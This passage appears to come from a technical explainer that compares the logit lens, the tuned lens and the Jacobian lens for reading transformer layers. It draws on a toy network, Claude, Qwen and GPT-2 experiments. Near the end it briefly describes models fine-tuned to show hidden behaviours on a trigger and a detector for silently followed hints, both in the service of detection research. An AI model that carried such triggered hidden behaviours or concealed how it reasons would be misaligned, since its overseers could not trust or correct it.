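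An offset can improve the loss because some tokens are common everywhere. The coin network's embedding is (1, 1) on every board, so no lens can use it to detect a coin. But if half the boards have a coin, a tuned lens can learn an offset that always gives about 0.47 for left, 0.46 for up and 0.07 for right. These are the average final probabilities, so the loss falls and the bias drops almost to zero, even though the lens has no information about the board. Low bias is not evidence that the lens is using information from the layer. A fairer baseline for the tuned lens would be the best constant prediction.

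This matters for a disagreement about early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used the tuned lens on four models and found that early readings are mostly very common tokens. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the top readings, compared with about a third of the final predictions. The paper interprets the early readings as the model's own first guesses, which later layers refine.

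The paper reports two checks on whether the lens was to blame. In the first, the average probability of each token in the early readings matched the final output. In the second, the lens was retrained with the influence of the word "the" on the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers.

Neither check separates the layer's contribution to the prediction from the offset's. A lens that gave the same prediction for every input would pass the first check, and even a much weaker training signal could train the offset to favor "the" because it is common. Removing the offset would be a more direct test. According to both papers, early layers contain little that the lens can use to predict the output, but that doesn't show that the model represents a guess such as "the". The offset may also matter less in these models than in Claude.

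The evidence for the tuned lens is stronger in the middle layers. In the same paper, the readings suggested that a model first gathers the permitted answers to a question and later chooses between them. The researchers copied activations from a sentiment task, where the answers are "positive" and "negative", into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied activations at an early layer, but answered with a sentiment when they did so at a late layer. The lens predicted the depth of this switch well in three of the four models, but not in Llama3-8B.

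### A transformer for tables

Coordinate mismatch can also arise outside language models. TabPFN v2 is a transformer that receives a table of examples and predicts a missing value in a new row, without further training. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar gave it tables based on simple formulas such as z = a × b + c, so they knew the correct answer and the steps towards it (*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, 2026). The output is a single number, so the logit lens gives a numerical estimate at each layer instead of a list of tokens.

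A linear probe could read the answer accurately at layer 5, but the plain lens's output came close to the answer only around layers 7 and 8. Gupta and colleagues conclude that TabPFN computes the answer early and then spends several layers preparing it for output. They call this a degree of inefficiency for simple tasks.

A coordinate mismatch would explain the gap, but the probe could also be doing the final addition itself. Gupta and colleagues found that a × b and c are both readable at layer 5 in the vector that becomes the answer. A linear probe can add them, so it could recover z even if TabPFN had not yet done the addition. Intervening on the probe's direction would test this.

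Coordinates may even differ between inputs at the same layer. When Gupta and colleagues pooled activations from separate tables, probes for the coefficients of a linear formula did badly. The probes did well when all the formulas were in one large table, but the researchers suspect that these probes identified which formula applied instead of reading its coefficients. A lens with one fixed map per layer could not correct for coordinates that change from table to table.

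### What each method supports

The coin network shows how the methods can disagree about the same layer without any of them being faulty. These are the results after layer 1 on a board with a coin:

| Method | Original | Rotated | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Up, 0.78 | Right, 0.74 | What the network would do without its later layers |
| Tuned lens | Left, 0.69 | Left, 0.69 | A linear map and offset can predict the final output from this layer |
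| Linear probe for a coin | Coin | Coin | The layer distinguishes boards with a coin from those without |
| Removing the coin feature | Move changes from left to up | Move changes from left to up | The network uses the feature to choose its move |

If the plain lens gives a sensible reading that changes appropriately with the input, this is evidence that the layer holds something close to the output format. A nonsensical reading may occur, for example, because the coordinates have changed, an average contribution is missing, or the network has not computed the answer yet.

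If the tuned lens succeeds where the plain one fails, and the offset alone does not do equally well, the layer contains information that predicts the answer. The network may not have reached the answer yet, however. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) states that both lenses measure how accessible a prediction is, but do not identify which layers compute it. The tuned lens is therefore well suited to estimating how early the final output becomes predictable. It is less suited to finding intermediate steps, because its training rewards replacing the intermediate answer, "Mars", with the final one, "red".

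## The Jacobian lens and its test on small models

Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, applies one matrix per layer before the output step. Each matrix describes how the final hidden vector responds, on average, to small changes at the layer being read, and is not trained to predict the output as the tuned lens's matrices are. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper that found that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps, introduced the J-lens in July 2026.

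### The average derivative

Here, each entry of the Jacobian gives the rate at which one coordinate of the final residual stream changes when one coordinate of h_l changes. In a language model, a change at position t can also affect later positions, because later tokens take in information from earlier ones. The J-lens therefore averages over positions t, over every position t' from t onwards, and over many prompts:

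J_l = average over prompts, t and t' ≥ t of [∂h_final(t') / ∂h_l(t)]

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

The formula becomes the logit lens when J_l is the identity matrix, because J_l h_l is then just h_l. In this special case, later layers pass on small changes unaltered.

The average is meant to separate the model's general tendency to output a word when a certain direction is active from that direction's effect in a particular prompt. Gurnee and colleagues want only the general tendency, so they averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Each sequence needs one backward pass per coordinate of the final vector, but the averaged matrix can then be reused for every reading.

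The definition leaves some choices open. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the computation stopped at the second-to-last layer's output because including the last block sometimes made the readings noisier. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that the published code sums over later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, whose activations are atypical. If every pair of positions counts equally and all prompts have the same length, summing only multiplies J_l by a constant, which the normalisation removes. Skipping positions can matter a great deal, as the GPT-2 results below show.

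### The reading for one feature

A feature that adds f × d to the stream contributes f × J_l d to J_l h_l, so its corrected logit weights are

J-lens logit weights = W_U J_l d

This has the same form as the tuned lens's W_U A_l d, but with an average derivative in place of the trained matrix A_l. It can also be computed one token at a time. Each token has a J-lens vector, the direction at layer l that raises the token's score fastest, and the feature's weight for that token is the dot product of d with this vector. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reads directions this way and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.

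These weights estimate part of a feature's total effect, since the derivative includes the responses of later layers, but only to small changes and only on average.

### How averaging can hide a sign change

The coin network shows what the average can lose. It has only one position, so J_1 is an average over boards. With a coin on the left, the second coordinate is above layer 2's threshold, and layer 2 moves any small increase in it to the first coordinate. On an empty board, the second coordinate is exactly at the threshold. Standard software sets the slope of a ReLU to zero there, so the increase stays where it is. The table gives the results after layer 1, with moves in the order left, up, right:

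| | Derivative from coin boards | Derivative from empty boards | Average, half the boards with a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) becomes | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Coin feature's logit weights | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 1, 1.5, 0.5 |
| Weight for left minus weight for up | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Reading on a coin board | 0.77, 0.19, 0.05 | 0.06, 0.78, 0.16 | 0.32, 0.60, 0.08 |
| Reading on an empty board | 0.77, 0.19, 0.05 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 0.57, 0.37, 0.06 |

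The coin feature favours left on coin boards and up on empty ones. The average shows only a mild preference for up, which hides this reversal. If two thirds of the boards had a coin, the average difference between left and up would be exactly zero, and the feature would look irrelevant to that choice.

The J-lens is less accurate when it reads the whole stream. With the average derivative, it ranks up first on a coin board and left first on an empty one, the opposite of what the network does. The derivative from coin boards alone still gives left 0.77 instead of the true 0.69, because the J-lens has no offset to account for the 1 that layer 2 subtracts.

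Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out in general what survives the averaging. For a direction d of length one, the length of J_l d is a product:

length of J_l d = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

Magnitude is the average size of the response to a small change along d. Lag coherence measures how well the responses agree across later positions, and context coherence measures how well they agree across prompts. In the coin network, the response has length 1 on every board, but the two kinds of board give perpendicular responses. Their average has length 0.71, so the context coherence is 0.71.

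Another test used a case in which the sign of the response flips. A two-layer transformer learned to predict tokens produced by three hidden states, each with two possible values. For some states, a "key" in the previous token determined whether the current token showed the state's true value or the opposite one. If the key flips the value half the time, an ideal predictor's responses cancel exactly, so the average derivative is zero even though the predictor uses the state. The J-lens ranked the three states in the expected order, from never flipped to flipped half the time. In the trained transformer, however, the context coherence of the state flipped half the time was well above zero, so the cancellation was less complete than in the ideal case.

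An average of many Jacobians can behave differently from all of them, and Ostrow and colleagues show such a mismatch in four open language models. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the J-lens is useful.

### Unspoken steps in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to work out a concept that is neither in the text nor the predicted next token, such as "Mars" in a question about a planet's colour. The researchers knew the concept in advance and chose one token position to look for it. A lens recovers the concept at k if the concept is among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. The final score combines many values of k and equals 1 if the concept always ranks first.

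The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for questions with an intermediate fact and for associations, but substantial for multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typos. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict that token is unlikely to show anything else.

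In the Mars example, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the logit lens gave only fragments such as "vah" until 58% of the way through the model. On a protein sequence and a face drawn in text characters, the J-lens gave sensible readings, while the logit lens gave mostly noise. In roughly the first third of the model, neither lens gave readable output.

A concept can appear in a reading without influencing the answer, so the researchers also edited the stream. They first removed its component along the intermediate concept's vector. On questions with an intermediate fact, this changed the output distribution, measured by KL divergence, about twice as much with J-lens vectors as with those of the other two lenses. They then swapped two concepts by exchanging the amounts of their vectors in the stream and leaving the rest unchanged. At all three model sizes tested, the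 swap changed the answer to the one implied by the new concept substantially more often with J-lens vectors than with the others. The swap is stronger evidence than the removal, because damage to the stream could also produce a large KL divergence but would rarely produce one specific new answer.

The order reverses when the lenses are compared on how well they match the model's own next-token prediction. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worst, behind even the plain logit lens through most of the network. The paper describes this as an advantage, since the J-lens is not meant to anticipate the output.

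A J-lens reading also covers only part of what a vector contains. The researchers used the model's activations to make a vector for each of many concepts, then approximated each vector with 16 J-lens vectors. The approximation accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but that part had most of the influence on what the model said. When the model had to name an item it was thinking of, swapping this part for another item's put the new item among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. The remainder, which token lists leave out, may matter for other tasks.

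The lens also fails to fully capture concepts that have no token of their own, so "blackmail" appeared in the readings as "black". Barez and colleagues list this among the method's main limitations, along with the fact that it works best in a certain range of layers.

### Nanda's review and replication

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper. Their responses appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Commentator Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, found the comparison of lenses persuasive and offered reasons why derivatives might work better than a trained map.

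A regression, such as the tuned lens, predicts what the final layer will probably contain given the current state. The best prediction includes everything that later layers are likely to compute. A derivative measures only which outputs would become more likely if a concept were very slightly stronger. According to Nanda, such a tiny change cannot set off new processing, so the result stays close to what the layer already contains.

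The coin network supports only half of this argument. A tiny change cannot switch layer 2 on, but on a coin board layer 2 is already on, so the derivative passes through it. The coin feature's weights from coin boards are 2, 1 and 0, which reflect what layer 2 computes rather than what layer 1 contains. If the J-lens shows "Mars" before "red" in Claude, the averaging is probably part of the reason. The step from Mars to red operates on few prompts, while a tendency to say "Mars" when the Mars direction is active should be much more general.

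Nanda also attributes much of the measured gain to future tokens. After "Michael Jordan", a model may already have retrieved "basketball", although the word is unlikely to come next. A lens that counts effects on later positions is more likely to find it. In the paper's variations, J-lenses limited to the current position were only mildly better than the logit lens. The scoring may understate their value, because a concept counts as recovered if it is found at any layer, and the logit lens can often find it in late layers. Gurnee and colleagues told Nanda that even these limited versions looked better in earlier layers.

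With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda tried to replicate the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They averaged over 25 prompts of 128 tokens and skipped the first four positions:

| Prompt set | J-lens's lead over the logit lens in Claude | Replication on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate fact | Modest | Doubtful |
| Association | Modest | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
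| Multilingual | Substantial | Successful for reading and for swaps |
| Order of operations | Substantial | Failed |
| Poetry | Substantial | Failed |
| Typo | Substantial | Successful |

The doubt about intermediate facts comes from a control. To change an answer of "Paris", an experimenter can swap the intermediate "France" for another country or swap "Paris" itself for another city. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Swapping France may work only because its vector overlaps with the Paris vector, so that replacing it also replaces part of Paris. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate fact worked better, which is evidence against this explanation there. Nanda suspects that the questions given to Qwen were too easy, and that experimenter error or a weaker model could explain the two failures.

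Nanda expects the J-lens to miss important concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. One reader of the review tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by using J-lens readings to detect whether the model had silently followed a hint. The detector scored 0.746 and a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.690, a gap smaller than the margin set in advance. On control inputs with nothing to detect, the detector scored 0.591. The reader considered this no better than chance, but the reported interval, 0.532 to 0.659, is entirely above 0.5.

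### Eleven layers of GPT-2 small

Claude and Qwen 3.6 27B are large models. In 2026 an independent researcher tested the J-lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million) and got the opposite result. The researcher rewrote the method from scratch and confirmed that its readings matched the logit lens exactly when J was set to the identity. The computed derivatives also agreed with the measured effects of small changes to within one part in a million. These checks make a simple programming error unlikely.

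The main test used 60 prompts that had played no part in fitting the lens. At each layer, it measured how highly each lens ranked the token that GPT-2 finally put first. With a J-lens fitted on 30 sequences, the median rank was in the thousands in early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two. For the logit lens, it was between 1 and 43 throughout. The researcher then changed the fitting and scoring in several ways:

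| Version of the test on GPT-2 small | Layers where the J-lens ranked the token higher |
|---|---|
| 30 fitting sequences | 0 of 11 |
| 150 fitting sequences | 0 of 11 |
| Shared output bias removed from both lenses | 0 of 11 |
| First 16 or 32 positions skipped in fitting | 0 of 11 |
| Only the largest 1% of the entries in J kept | 7 of 11 |

On GPT-2 medium, the logit lens did better than the J-lens at 22 of 23 layers. The post counts the remaining layer as a win for the J-lens, with a rank of 221 against 220. Lower ranks are better, so by these figures the J-lens narrowly lost there too, though the difference is small enough to call it a tie.

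### Common tokens and good ranks

The third row of the table tests whether either lens scores well just by favouring common tokens. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a learned bias, which contributes the same logits to every reading from either lens. In a sample of 300,000 tokens, these logits correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of each token's frequency. A lens that added nothing to the bias would therefore still rank frequent tokens highly, and these are often the right answer.

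Removing the bias worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. Most of the logit lens's apparent success at that layer thus came from token frequency. The J-lens's new rank is also worse than the roughly 25,000 that a random ordering of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give, so something in its reading pushed the correct tokens down.

The J-lens's good result in the last row is misleading. Cutting J down produced a lens that gives almost the same common tokens for every prompt, much as the tuned lens's offset can. The top five tokens were all generic fillers such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts. The remaining entries of J came from two coordinates in which GPT-2 is known to have extremely large activations. A rank metric needs a baseline that uses a fixed list of frequent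 tokens, and someone also needs to read the lens's top tokens.

### How much the GPT-2 result counts against the J-lens

The main test measures recovery of the next token, on which the J-lens also did worst in Claude, so the GPT-2 result agrees with the original paper on this point. This weakness would be a problem for anyone using the J-lens to see how early a prediction forms, but the paper never recommends it for that.

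The researcher's second test, which is closer to the J-lens's purpose, scored readings from layer 9 of GPT-2 small on each of the next five tokens in the text. The J-lens should outperform the logit lens on this test if it captures what the model is disposed to output later. But it scored 8 to 9 nats worse at every distance, where a nat is a factor of e in probability.

That gap is suspiciously large. Guessing uniformly among 50,257 tokens gives a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats. The logit lens is unlikely to predict words several positions ahead with a loss below 3 nats, so the J-lens probably did worse than uniform guessing, which would require giving high probability to wrong tokens. A score based on log-probability heavily penalizes this overconfidence, even if the right words are fairly near the top of the list. Ranks corrected for token frequency would have been more informative.

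The choice of five tokens may also be unfavourable, because the J-lens averages over all later positions in a 128-token sequence. According to the analysis by Ostrow and colleagues, this averaging favours information that stays the same from word to word, such as the topic, over information that changes quickly, such as the part of speech. The identity of a particular upcoming token depends on both.

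The J-lens's disadvantage on future tokens was smaller on GPT-2 medium than on GPT-2 small for each of the next five tokens, although the post describes it as growing with model size. The gaps on GPT-2 medium were 5.0, 6.8, 7.2, 7.2 and 7.3 nats, with most of the increase between the first token and the second.

In GPT-2, skipping more of the early positions when fitting the J-lens reduced its average rank in early layers from 8,320 with none skipped to 1,937 with 16 and 408 with 32. A few unusual positions seem to dominate the average in GPT-2, whereas leaving out the first several tokens made no meaningful difference in Claude. The rank was still improving at the last setting tried, so a better fit might close more of the gap with the logit lens, although 408 is still far behind it.

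Neither test on GPT-2 involved finding unspoken intermediate steps or editing the model along J-lens vectors, the tasks on which the J-lens performed better in Claude. GPT-2 small may be too weak to work out many such steps. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so the J-lens has less to correct. The results are good evidence against using the J-lens as a general replacement for the logit lens on GPT-2, but weak evidence about whether it finds intermediate concepts in small models.

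### Other small models

The online tutorial *The Jacobian lens* runs a fitted J-lens on Qwen3.5-0.8B and reports that it makes middle layers legible where the logit lens gives noise. This suggests that the J-lens can help even in small models, but a demonstration is weaker evidence than a scored comparison.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the J-lens and the logit lens on Minerva-7B, looking for prompts where a lens ranked the true answer in its top ten although the model did not give it. In early layers, six prompts met this test only with the J-lens and four only with the logit lens, which the paper interprets as noise. In middle layers, four met it only with the J-lens and none only with the logit lens. If each of those four had been equally likely to favour either lens, all four would favour the J-lens one time in 16. The top-ten cut-off also exaggerates the difference,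 since these four answers ranked 8th or 9th with the J-lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* has the most relevant test for reading individual features, because it decodes single directions instead of whole activations. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B to show hidden behaviours when the prompt contains a trigger. They compared the model's weights before and after this training, extracted the directions that had changed most, and checked how highly each lens ranked a word that names the behaviour.

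Using J_l improved the word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. But in a single list combining all layers, the J-lens rarely did better than the logit lens, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. A reader who looks for words that recur across layers would therefore tend to pick out these artifacts of the lens.

A refinement called the J++-lens did better than the logit lens in all 12 settings and put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of them. The method sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the derivative within each cluster, and combines the eight averages using weights chosen so that the lens finds the intermediate step on practice questions with known answers. A cluster that mostly adds noise gets a small or even negative weight.

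Clustering would separate coin boards from empty boards in the coin network, but the J++-lens then merges the clusters into one matrix per layer. If the merge gave all the weight to coin boards, the lens would correctly read the coin feature as favouring left when there is a coin. But it would also read every empty board as left, at 0.77, although the network goes up on those boards.
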